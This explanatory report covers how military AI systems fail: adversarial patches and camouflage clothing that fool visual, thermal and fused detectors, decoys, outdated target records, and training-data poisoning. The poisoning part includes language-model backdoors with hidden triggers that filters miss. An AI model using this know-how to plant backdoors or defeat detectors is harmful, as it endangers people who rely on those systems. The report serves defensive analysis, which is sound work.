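The proof works because a small change to the image only slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap, so most of the copies that gave the original answer remain likely. In the worst case, a change of size *d* lowers the probability of that answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half as long as *d* is less than *R*. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is 2.33 and the radius *R* is 1.16. At worst, a change of size 0.5 would then lower the probability to 91 per cent, and a change of size 1 would lower it to 63 per cent.

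A radius of 1.16 allows only a tiny change to an image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, on a scale from 0 to 1, it allows each value to change by about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital photograph. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 5 per cent of the image, but changing each of its 7,500 values by 0.5 makes a change of size 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 37 times the certified radius. The certificate would cover a change of 0.5 to all three values of one pixel, but not the same change to two pixels.

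More noise gives a larger certified radius only if the classifier can still recognise the object. Certifying the patch at the same probability would require noise with a standard deviation (σ) of nearly 19, on an image whose values range from 0 to 1.

The system also has to estimate *p*, which takes time. To be 99.9 per cent confident that *p* is at least 0.99, it has to classify at least 688 noisy copies, even if they all give the same answer. A certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change, so the system may mistake a picture of a convincing dummy howitzer for a real one and still give it a large certified radius.

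Other methods directly certify a detector against patches of any pattern, but the designer must specify the number and size of the patches in advance. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested two of these methods under such restrictions. Against a single patch, the methods raised average precision from between 32 and 44 to about 70. The best uncertified defence reached 86 to 87. However, Zheng and colleagues also found that many uncertified defences can fail against attacks designed specifically to overcome them.

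### Trials with real cars and people

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an early aerial trial of printed patches attached to three cars. The cars were filmed from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. Patches on the roof reduced the detector's average confidence score by between 25 and 80 per cent. A car with a lower score may still be detected. With a detection threshold of 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.95 would still be detected after a 25 per cent reduction, but not after an 80 per cent one.

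In the street scene, the patch on the white car reduced the score by 80 per cent in the shade and 71 per cent in the sun. The patch on the grey car reduced it by about 75 per cent when the car was parked and 66 per cent when at least part of the scene was moving. Strips laid on the ground around a car worked better than roof patches in simulation but worse in reality. Woo and Lee, who rely on these 2021 measurements for their physical results, suggest that a roof patch stays visible and moves with the car. Small errors of placement or changes of viewpoint can spoil a pattern on the ground.

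The thermal trial by Zhu and colleagues, published in August 2026, is larger. Eight volunteers wore ordinary coats, coats with randomly placed insulating patches, or coats with patches positioned to fool a detector. All the coats looked normal to an ordinary camera. A thermal camera took 6,000 images of the volunteers as they turned on the spot 3, 5 and 7 metres away. The detector, a version of YOLOv9 trained on thermal images, missed people in ordinary coats 7 per cent of the time indoors and 8 per cent outdoors. Those figures rose to 27 and 23 per cent with randomly placed patches, and to 80 and 77 per cent with the designed pattern. Hiding some body heat therefore had a modest effect, and most of the remaining increase in misses came from the arrangement of the patches.

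The pattern worked from every direction, with a miss rate above 77 per cent at 5 metres, though it was weaker from the side. Volunteers facing the camera went undetected more than 78 per cent of the time at 3 to 8 metres. The effect fell quickly beyond that because the pattern became too small in the image. Weather made little difference, with miss rates of 78 per cent in sunshine, 76 under cloud and 75 in fog. But above about 30 degrees Celsius, the patches are nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades. Crossing the arms covered part of the pattern and reduced the miss rate from 81 to 61 per cent.

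These distances do not apply directly to a drone, because the pattern's effect depends more on how many pixels it covers than on its distance in metres. A long lens could therefore make the pattern effective from further away. A drone searching a wide area might see each person as only a few pixels, which would probably blur the pattern but also make the person harder to detect even without it.

Camouflage also works better when the opponent knows which detector it has to fool. In simulation, the pattern designed against YOLOv9 caused that detector to miss 86 per cent of people, but nine other detectors missed only 26 to 58 per cent. A pattern designed against three detectors at once caused those nine to miss 70 to 81 per cent, although it had not been designed for any of them. It also did better than the YOLOv9 pattern against these detectors in the physical trial. Keeping a detector secret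 therefore gives some protection, but less against an opponent who designs a pattern to fool several detectors. None of the nine defences that Zhu and colleagues tested digitally reduced the miss rate by much. The best, adversarial training with a fixed set of altered images, lowered it from 86 to 75 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues obtained better results for defences against printed patches. They photographed 30 patches with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres and found that average precision rose from 60 to 85 as the distance increased. Brighter light also weakened the patches. The defences did worst when the patch faced within 30 degrees of the camera. PAD, one of the strongest defences on digital images, did less well in the physical test because it sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them from the picture. It also needed about 30 seconds per image, which is too long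 for a drone in flight.

Natural-looking patches disrupt detection less than conspicuous ones, but defences also do less to counter them. In the same benchmark's digital tests, conspicuous patches reduced average precision to between 34 and 44 without a defence, while natural-looking ones left it above 70. Six defences raised the score by at most 13 points against natural-looking patches and by as much as 43 against conspicuous ones. A human reviewer may help, since *VFACamou* (2026) notes that people can easily spot many patterns designed to fool detectors. However, the same study tries to design clothing that deceives both a drone's detector and a human observer.

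The available figures for radar come from simulation. *SAIPAS* (2025) models reflectors placed around a target to make a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) recognition model give the wrong answer. The reflectors succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time when their designer knew the radar's viewing angle, but 37 per cent of the time when the designer had only examples from directions 90 degrees apart. A radar that views the target from several unpredictable directions would therefore be harder to fool, as long as its operators compare the results.

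Some studies described as physical tests are much further from the battlefield. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested patterns on 1:24 scale model cars. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used printed models 18 centimetres long and a projector. It reports that every attack succeeded, but that there were too few images to calculate a reliable average precision. Such tests show that a pattern can still work after being printed or projected and then photographed, but not how well it would work on a muddy vehicle seen from a moving drone.

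### When another sensor helps

A thermal camera can find a person in the dark when an ordinary camera shows nothing, and the ordinary camera adds detail when there is light. Combining them works well in poor conditions because night and bad weather rarely affect both in the same way. Shaza Arif, writing on The Forge in 2025, recommended using independent types of sensor in contested environments too, so that an attack on one would not disable the whole system.

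However, an opponent may prepare for both ordinary and thermal cameras. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, tested clothing that carries a different pattern for each. The trial involved five volunteers, indoors and outdoors, at different times of day and at distances of 2 to 15 metres, and produced 5,220 pairs of images. The detectors missed people in ordinary clothing 9 to 20 per cent of the time and people in the special clothing 61 to 79 per cent of the time.

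The trial tested four ways of using the two cameras. Early fusion merges the images before detection, middle fusion merges the features the network extracts from each, and late fusion merges the two sets of detections. The fourth runs a separate detector on each camera. Under attack, the three fused detectors had miss rates of 74 to 79 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the separate ordinary-camera detector and 64 per cent for the thermal one. Fusion alone therefore gave no protection against clothing designed to fool both cameras.

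The stage at which a system merges its data also affects how much one corrupted input can distort the result. Early and middle fusion produce a single answer from mixed data, so a strong false signal from one camera can outweigh a correct signal from the other without leaving two results to compare. Similarly, in the navigation systems described earlier, the sensor that the software rates as most precise can dominate the estimate. Separate detectors at least reveal a disagreement, which can prompt the system to check again.

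Separate detectors can also be harder to fool with a pattern designed for another arrangement. In simulation, clothing designed to defeat an early-fusion detector succeeded every time against that detector, but only 1 per cent of the time against the separate ones. One pattern designed against all four arrangements together succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time against each. It also succeeded 76 to 99 per cent of the time against four other detectors not used in its design.

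A system with separate detectors needs a rule for when they disagree. It can report a person if either camera detects one, which makes hiding harder. For ordinary clothing, the separate miss rates were 9.4 and 11.6 per cent, so both cameras would miss the same person only about 1 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. For the special clothing, the rates were 61.2 and 64.4 per cent, so both would miss the same person between 26 and 61 per cent of the time, depending on how much their misses overlap. The true figure is probably well above 26 per cent because distance, angle and posture affect both patterns at once.

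Reporting anything that either camera detects also makes decoys more effective, since a decoy has to fool only one camera. If each camera independently raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of scenes, this rule produces false alarms in nearly 10 per cent. Requiring both cameras to agree reduces that to 0.25 per cent and forces a decoy to look right to both, but an opponent can then hide a real vehicle by defeating either one. With two sensors, a designer therefore has to choose whether to make hiding or imitation harder.

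A third sensor eases this choice. If a system has an ordinary camera, a thermal camera and a radar, and accepts the answer that at least two of them support, an opponent has to fool two sensors either to hide a vehicle or to pass off a dummy as real. Radar helps because it responds to shape and material more than to colour or warmth. A painted wooden howitzer might fool the ordinary camera, but it would need a heater to fool the thermal camera and suitable reflectors to fool the radar. Each addition makes the decoy more expensive, but some decoys in Ukraine already have heated barrels.

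The advantage disappears if one measure fools two sensors. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a printed patch for vehicles whose colours also determine how it looks in infrared, so it disturbs both the ordinary and the infrared camera. The two cameras would then outvote the radar even if the radar were right. In thick fog the ordinary camera may contribute nothing, and with only two sensors left, the choice is again between missing real vehicles and accepting dummies.

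## What happens when the training data or stored records are corrupted?

A detector learns from labelled images, and a targeting system looks up stored facts about a site. If those images or facts are wrong, the system can fail even when its sensors work perfectly and nobody interferes with them during the mission. Some of these errors are accidental, and a remedy for them may do nothing against errors that an opponent plants.

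### Random errors, old facts and planted ones

Suppose a team trains a model to tell howitzers from trucks, and tired annotators swap the two labels at random with probability *p*. In a group of similar images, of which a share *s* really show howitzers, the share labelled "howitzer" becomes

*p* + (1 − 2*p*)*s*

If *p* is below one half, this share is above one half exactly when *s* is, so the more common label is still the right one. But the margin between the two labels shrinks, so the team needs roughly 1/(1 − 2*p*)² times as many images to be equally sure of the answer, or about 2.8 times as many if *p* is 20 per cent.

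Training can also allow for wrong labels. If engineers know that *p* is 20 per cent, and 68 per cent of the labels in a group are "howitzer", they can reverse the formula and calculate that the true share is 80 per cent. This assumes that the mistakes don't depend on what an image shows. If the annotators mistake every T-90 tank under netting for a Leopard 2, all the labels in that group agree, and more images labelled by the same people will not reveal the error.

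An outdated record was correct when somebody wrote it. If 2 per cent of the buildings on a list change use each year, about 18 per cent of the entries will be wrong after ten years.

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. Some poisoning lowers a model's accuracy overall. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged and alters the model's answer only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular mark. The National Academies call backdoors "particularly insidious" because an opponent can plant them without changing any labels.

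### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and other reports give higher figures. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the school building from a neighbouring military base went up between 2013 and 2016. The school later had a sports field, painted walls and three public entrances. Yet people briefed on the investigation's preliminary findings said the target data passed to the American command still labelled the building as military.

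Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed sources. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the official targeting database. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the target-development software warned users about old records, and that commanders in a hurry ignored the warnings.

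AI's role is less certain. Investigators reportedly found that staff relied too heavily on Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir, and apparently expected it to catch outdated intelligence. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. By mid-October the Pentagon had not published its findings, and President Trump has said he does not think the United States was to blame. None of these reports suggests that Iran planted false data.

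If the accounts are right, a record needs the date of the last observation as well as the date of the last review, because repeated reviews of old imagery can make an entry look current. Getting fresh observations can take a long time, though. The Los Angeles Times describes an effort that began in 2017 to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Since an opponent can falsify public sources too, a mismatch is a reason to check the entry again, but it doesn't prove the entry is wrong.

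### Why an opponent can reach the training set

Military training data are scarce. Vasankari (2026), a former Finnish naval officer, concludes in the doctoral thesis *War Machine Learning* that the supply and quality of data limit military AI more than the algorithms do. Footage from active operations is often too sensitive to move or too large to transmit, according to Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*. Errors matter more in a small dataset. The collection of military vehicle photographs described earlier has 24 training images of each type, so three wrong labels for one type would corrupt an eighth of its examples.

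An opponent can also corrupt training data without breaking into a computer, by controlling what there is to photograph. The National Academies list camouflage, concealment and deception among the ways to corrupt both the data and its labels. If an annotator mistakes a dummy howitzer for a real one, its image enters the training set labeled as a howitzer, and the next model is then more likely to accept dummies of that design. Developers can use computer-generated images instead of real footage, and an opponent has less influence over these, but they can show only what their designers already know about the enemy's equipment.

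Armies have to keep updating their models, even though new training data may be corrupted, because enemy equipment and methods keep changing. Andreas Hellander, head of the Swedish company Scaleout, says in Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) that models without updates risk losing relevance when people need them most.

### Models that keep learning in the field

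Scaleout, whose software selected its own target in the Swedish drone trial, also builds systems that retrain models close to the front. At an air base in Uppsala in June 2026, its field computers kept training after losing contact with the central laboratory and synchronised their results when the connection returned, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дроны НАТО обойдут РЭБ*. A unit that moves from desert to city could therefore adapt its model while an opponent jams its links.

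Hellander describes the retraining process in TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’*. Small drones usually run a model without changing it, and a computer on the ground retrains it. Software picks out the video frames most likely to improve the model, such as those with uncertain detections or unfamiliar objects, and a person labels them. The computer retrains the model on these frames and tests it against a benchmark. The new version can then run alongside the old one without controlling anything (shadow mode) until an operator approves it.

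Where policy and connections allow, sites then combine their training through federated learning. Each site trains the model on its own images and sends a central computer only the resulting model changes, which the computer merges into a shared version.

This process has human checks, but corrupted data can still enter it. The software looks for unfamiliar objects, so a new type of decoy is more likely than ordinary scenery to reach the annotator. Nobody elsewhere can correct a site's labels while it is cut off, and its mistakes can spread to every other site once it reconnects. Hellander says that sites still have to secure, validate and audit the updates. RBC-Ukraine mentions no attempt to feed the field computers false data during the June trial, so the trial is evidence of resistance to lost connections but not to poisoning.

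### What a filter cannot see

One defence is to discard unusual examples before training. A typical filter measures how far each example lies from the rest and removes the most distant. This catches corrupted files, gross labelling errors and crude poison. But if the poisoned examples look the same as clean ones in every feature the filter measures, the filter removes the same proportion of both. A filter that discards 5 per cent of the clean data will then leave 950 of 1,000 poisoned examples in place. It may also discard the first few genuine photographs of a new enemy vehicle because they are unusual.

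Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Homeopathic Learning*. They instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it produce lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list of integers, so the data contained no German. A second copy of the original model, trained on a mixture that included these lists, learned to answer ordinary questions in German whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt. Someone reading the lists one by one would have found nothing wrong. This hidden transfer requires both models to start from the same original, so it matters most where developers use one model's output to train another.

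Inspectors may also never see the poisoned data, because a very small amount can be enough. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean data there was. An inspector who read 1,000 documents at random from a million would have a 22 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250. The amount needed varies with the task. In another study that Clarke and colleagues cite, poisoning less than about 5 per cent of the human preference data used to train a model failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every request.

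### When clean data make the poison stronger

A November 2026 study by Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Engineers would normally expect it to weaken the effect or at worst leave it unchanged. A model trained on 5,000 of the poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, made without the German instruction or the name, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the name appeared in the prompt and never if it did not. Extra training does not explain the result, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and a model trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists answered in German at most 4 per cent of the time.

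Their explanation is that the poisoned lists are ambiguous. Each one combines the number task with the name, so either could be what goes with German. Training tends to make the smallest change that fits the data, and the task is a much larger part of each example than the name, so the model links German to the task. The link stays hidden in ordinary questions because they don't involve number lists. The clean lists contain the same task without any connection to German, so only the name can explain the German in the poisoned lists.

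A simple statistical model puts this into a formula. The fraction of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give an *L* of 3 per cent, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists raises it to 76 per cent. The formula does not cover every result. One of the two language models did learn the behaviour from poison alone, once it had about 50,000 examples.

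The effect also occurs in image recognition. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then retrained it with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". The patch then almost always made the network read these five digits as 7, whether or not the retraining also included clean images. When it included only the poisoned images, the patch made the network misread the other digits as 7 just 9.8 per cent of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that to 60.5 per cent, so the clean data had spread the backdoor to digits that had never been poisoned. Without the patch, the network misread at most 0.3 per cent of those digits as 7.

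These experiments used small models and poison that the researchers had made themselves, and nobody has yet shown the effect in a military detector. They still undermine the practice of approving each batch of data separately. According to *Une startup soutenue par l'OTAN développe des modèles d'IA légers*, Scaleout's headquarters computers retrain models on new battlefield data from several sources. If one source's images share an incidental feature, such as a camera's on-screen markings, that feature could act as a trigger once the images are mixed with similar ones from elsewhere. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing, but have not tested this.

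### Merging updates from many units

As with sensor readings, a central computer that merges model updates from many sites can take their median, or another robust average, so that one compromised site cannot shift the shared model far.

Unlike sensors that measure the same distance, honest sites may have good reason to disagree. Suppose seven units are fighting in forest and two in a town. The two in the town send an update of 1, which the model needs to recognise vehicles among buildings, and the other seven send 0. The median of the nine updates is 0, so the shared model learns nothing from the town, even though the sites were combined to learn from such differences. Robust averages also fail if one design of decoy fools the annotators at most of the sites, because the majority is then wrong.

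The centre cannot easily investigate a suspicious update either. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) advertises that selection, labelling and training all happen on the local computer, with no data leaving the site. This protects secret footage, but staff elsewhere see only the change to the model, not the images and labels that produced it.

### Provenance and retesting

Provenance is a record of where data came from. For each image it would include the sensor, the date, the annotator and every model version trained on it. If a unit later discovers that some howitzers in the images were dummies, engineers can find the affected models, remove the images and retrain. Without the record, they may have to discard all the data from that period. Hellander's list of what users should know about a model covers what produced it, which platforms it ran on, where its limits were and who approved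 it.

Even a perfect record cannot show that a scene was genuine. A digital signature may prove that a particular drone took a photograph on a particular morning, but the howitzer in the photograph could still be a wooden decoy.

Testing a new model on images kept out of training is a good way to find general damage. With 1,000 test images, a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent is far larger than chance would produce. The test images need to come from a separate source and be held separately, because a model that has learned to classify dummies as howitzers will score well on a test whose labels contain the same mistake.

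Backdoors are much harder to find this way. The digit-reading network would have passed any test without patched images, and shadow mode would also miss a backdoor if its trigger did not appear during the trial. The National Academies consider testing every possible trigger intractable. They recommend restricting access to the data and having specialist teams search for likely attacks. They also recommend monitors that check performance during use, which testers can try out by planting their own backdoor.

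Batches that are harmless separately can be harmful together, so the final test has to be on the combined model. This test takes time, and Hellander hopes to release several new versions within one day or operation. An army could let each site use its own update at once and share it only after the combined model has passed. A bad batch would then affect only one unit, but the others would spend longer facing new camouflage with an older model.

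## How should a system act when it cannot tell which situation it is in?

A vehicle with working sensors, a good position fix and a well-tested model can still reach a fork in the road without knowing what lies ahead. Its planning software can weigh each possible situation by its probability, or prepare for the worst plausible one. The first approach is vulnerable to deception by an opponent, while the second can make the vehicle so cautious that it achieves very little.

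### Planning over beliefs

Suppose a surveillance vehicle has to get past the compound in the earlier example. The direct route is worth 10 if the site is dormant and −40 if it is an ambush. A detour is worth 2 in either case. If the probability of an ambush is *p*, the average value of the direct route is

10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*

The direct route is worth more than the detour's 2 only if *p* is below 16 per cent. At even odds it is worth −15, so the vehicle should take the detour.

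The vehicle can also stop and listen for radio traffic. With the probabilities used earlier (0.9 for a quiet reading at a dormant site and 0.6 at an ambush site), four quiet readings lower the chance of an ambush from 50 to 16.5 per cent, which is still just too high to take the direct route. A fifth lowers it to about 12 per cent. The direct route now seems to be worth 4.2, so the vehicle takes it. But if the ambushers were imitating a dormant site, the chance of an ambush is still 50 per cent and the route is still worth −15.

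Engineers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. In a POMDP the system can't see the state, so it plans with its belief instead. The value of a belief *b* is

*V*(*b*) = max over actions *a* of [ *r*(*b*, *a*) + γ × Σ Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*) × *V*(*b*ₒ) ]

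Here *r*(*b*, *a*) is the average immediate reward, and the sum runs over every observation *o* that might follow. The belief *b*ₒ is the one Bayes' rule would give after observing *o*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The best action has the highest total of immediate reward and expected future value, taking into account what the system will have learned by then.

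### What is another look worth?

Information has value in this equation only if it might change what the system does. A single radio reading has no value, because even a quiet one leaves a 40 per cent chance of an ambush, and the vehicle would still take the detour. A planner that looked only one reading ahead would therefore never take the first reading.

Taking five readings can improve the average result if the vehicle takes the direct route only when all five are quiet. All five are quiet 59 per cent of the time at a dormant site and 8 per cent of the time at an ambush site. The average result under this rule is 2.73, compared with 2 for taking the detour at once, so the vehicle should take the readings only if the time and fuel they use reduce the result by less than 0.73. Perfect knowledge of the site would raise the average to 6, so information about the site can add at most 4.

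These values also depend on the observation model. Against ambushers who imitate a dormant site, the same plan averages −8, far worse than not listening at all. A different sensor may be more useful. Suppose a thermal camera detects warm engines 90 per cent of the time at an ambush site and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time at a dormant one. A single look is then worth 1.5, about twice as much as five radio readings, and radio silence does not reduce its value.

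### Planning for the worst case

In robust planning, the designer specifies an ambiguity set, which contains every model of the world that the planner still treats as possible, and the planner chooses the actions with the best worst-case result over that set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this as a game in which the planner first chooses a policy and an adversary, often called "Nature", then chooses the model that is worst for that policy.

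The robust Bellman equation breaks this problem into single steps:

*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [ min over models θ in *U* of { *r*(*s*, *a*, θ) + γ × Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, θ) × *V*(*s′*) } ]

*U* is the ambiguity set, and *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, θ) is the probability under model θ that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*. For each action, the planner finds the model that gives the lowest total of immediate reward and future value. It then takes the action whose lowest total is highest.

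Suppose the ambiguity set at the fork contains the careless ambusher and the imitator from the earlier example. After five quiet readings, the direct route is worth 4.2 under the careless model and −15 under the imitator model, so its worst case is −15. The detour is worth 2 under both models, so the robust vehicle takes it, and would still do so after a hundred quiet readings.

A planner that gives each model a probability may decide differently. If it believes that 10 per cent of ambushers are imitators, it takes the direct route after six quiet readings. If it believes that more than about 19 per cent are, no number of quiet readings is enough. The difficulty is knowing what percentage to use, since ambushers who learn how the vehicle decides have every reason to imitate. (Planning against an opponent who chooses strategically is a problem for game theory.)

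The equation is valid only if the worst case can be different in every state, a property called rectangularity. Suppose the vehicle must pass two compounds held by the same unit. A rectangular set allows that unit to be careless at one and an imitator at the other, even if this makes no sense, so the planner may be more cautious than necessary. But without rectangularity the general problem is strongly NP-hard, according to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), so nobody knows an efficient method for every case. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui with the first efficient methods for computing the robust equation, both published in 2005.

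Designers often build the set of possible models around frequencies in past data, making it wider where they have fewer observations. Grand-Clément shows that the worst-case guarantee then holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true model. This protects against having too little data, but not against an ambusher who behaves unlike any in the data.

The vehicle is uncertain about both the site and the kind of ambusher it faces. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) handles both kinds of uncertainty together by planning for the worst of a finite set of POMDPs. In its example, a plan tuned to one of three possible obstacle positions does not solve the task in every position. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the possible worlds as differing in their transitions and rewards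 but sharing one observation model. To use this definition at the compound, a designer would have to model radio silence as something the ambushers do rather than as a property of the sensor.

Remembering past results can make a robust planner less cautious. In a simple example adapted from Grand-Clément, one of two roads is always clear and the other always blocked, but the planner isn't told which. A fixed rule can do no better than choose at random each time, so it succeeds on half of the trips. A planner that remembers its first trip succeeds on every later one. Memory helps here because the adversary chooses which road to block only once, before the first trip, and it would be useless if the adversary could move the obstacle between trips.

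### A planner that grows less cautious

*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) applies this idea to an uncrewed aircraft that works alongside crewed ones. The aircraft alternates between sensing and flying to a neighbouring location in a network. Each location has a threat of unknown type. Prior intelligence supplies a finite list of threat prototypes, such as a radar that transmits continuously, one that switches on and off, or a passive listener. Each prototype is a probability model of what the aircraft will observe, how likely it is to be detected and where it will be next.

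The planner starts with every prototype in each location's ambiguity set. After each observation, it updates the probability of each prototype at that location with Bayes' rule, then removes any whose probability has fallen below a set limit. If one prototype's probability rises above a much higher limit, the planner removes all the others. At regular intervals, it solves the robust Bellman equation again with the remaining prototypes. The planner therefore becomes less cautious at each location as it learns about the threat there, and once only one prototype is left, it treats that prototype as certain.

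The reward adds the value of the observations to a bonus for visiting neglected locations, then subtracts penalties for moving, sensing and being detected. It does not include the value of telling prototypes apart. The planner also treats the ambiguity sets as fixed while it calculates. Although it learns from routine observations, it therefore does not choose an action for what that action might reveal, as a POMDP planner would.

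Choi and Li prove that the difference in value between the robust plan and a plan based on the most probable prototypes shrinks to zero as the remaining prototypes become more alike. They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true expected value is no lower than the worst-case value the planner calculated, where δ is the chance that at least one location's set no longer contains its true prototype. This guarantee applies to the average result, so an individual mission can still fall below the calculated value. The chance of error grows with the number of locations. If each of 12 locations independently had a 1 per cent chance of losing its true prototype, δ would be about 11 per cent.

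They compared the adaptive planner in simulation with a static robust planner, which never removes a prototype, and a nominal planner, which always relies on the most probable one. The main tests used 12 locations, three prototypes and four sensing modes, with 100 runs each. The first had 2,000 steps and bell-shaped (Gaussian) observations. The second had 3,000 steps and more irregular observations, which made the prototypes harder to tell apart. The table gives averages per run.

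| Test | Planner | Value of observations | Exposures | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Adaptive | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| Gaussian | Nominal | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| Gaussian | Static robust | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |
| Irregular | Adaptive | 7,335 | 77 | 4,417 |
| Irregular | Nominal | 8,415 | 109 | −154 |
| Irregular | Static robust | 3,210 | 88 | −1,998 |

The nominal planner collected the most valuable observations in both tests but lost its advantage through exposure. The static planner always used the sensing mode that was safest when the threat was unknown, yet in the first test its aircraft was detected more than twice as often as the adaptive planner's. Each prototype had a sensing mode that suited it, and a planner that never identified the threat could not use that mode. Constant caution therefore made the aircraft both less safe and less useful, although Choi and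 Li note that their set-up rewards planners that identify threats correctly.

In a third set of tests, on networks of 9 to 40 locations over 8,000 steps, the adaptive planner had the highest total reward on every network. It averaged 103 to 152 exposures, compared with about 365 for the static planner and 402 to 931 for the nominal one. It took up to about 5,200 steps to settle on one prototype at every location it could reach. Computing time was not an obstacle, since each step took about 32 milliseconds in the first test.

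### An imitator outside the model

Choi and Li write that adversaries may act strategically to deceive the aircraft, but their model assigns each location one fixed prototype instead of treating the threat as a second decision-maker. The simulator draws observations from the same probability models that the planner uses, and in every experiment the threat had no effect on where the aircraft went next. The results show that the planner can quickly identify a threat that behaves as one of its models predicts, which is much easier than dealing with a threat that is trying to be misidentified.

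Suppose the planner at the compound has only two prototypes, "dormant" and "careless ambusher", and locks on at 95 per cent. Eight quiet readings are enough for it to remove the ambusher. If imitators hold the site, the true prototype was never in the set and the guarantee does not apply. The planner can't correct the mistake later, because its rule only removes prototypes. The update also ignores exposures. If the site kept detecting the vehicle, the planner would count the penalties but would not become less sure that the site was dormant.

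The designer could add "imitator" as a third prototype. If all three prototypes started with equal probabilities, "imitator" would stay in the set, because radio readings cannot distinguish it from "dormant". The guarantee would then hold, but the planner would never become less cautious at that site without another kind of sensor.

In *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty*, Norris, Lee and colleagues (2026) include an opponent who reacts. They simulate placing 20 military assets, such as aircraft and munitions, at bases before a conflict. If the opponent sees where the assets are, it becomes more likely to choose attacks that would hit them. The robust planner therefore alternates between placing the assets and recalculating the likely attacks, until the placement stops changing or ten rounds have passed.

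In one case, the planner's intelligence gave a 95 per cent chance of no attack and a 5 per cent chance of a devastating attack on the most valuable base. A simple planner that took these probabilities at face value put everything at that base. The plans were scored on efficiency, which combines readiness, coverage and cost. When the opponent could always see the placement, the simple plan lost 64 per cent of its efficiency and the robust plan lost about 8 per cent. But in two of the other three cases, the robust plan scored less than half as much as the simple one against an opponent who saw everything. The robust plan's repeated adjustments had led it back towards the threatened base.

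A simpler rule, which ranks each base by its worst case, also did better than this method in a separate comparison covering the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Modelling the opponent's reaction can therefore help against a deceptive threat, but repeated adjustment does not reliably find the best response.

### The price of caution

The price of robustness is the performance a system gives up in the expected situation by preparing for others. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) credits the idea to Bertsimas and Sim. At the fork, the system expects any ambushers to be careless. If they are, always taking the detour gives 2 and listening five times gives 2.73, so the price of robustness is 0.73. If the ambushers imitate, the detour does about 10 better than listening. Leaving aside any loss from listening itself, the detour is the better choice if the chance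 of facing imitators is more than about 7 per cent.

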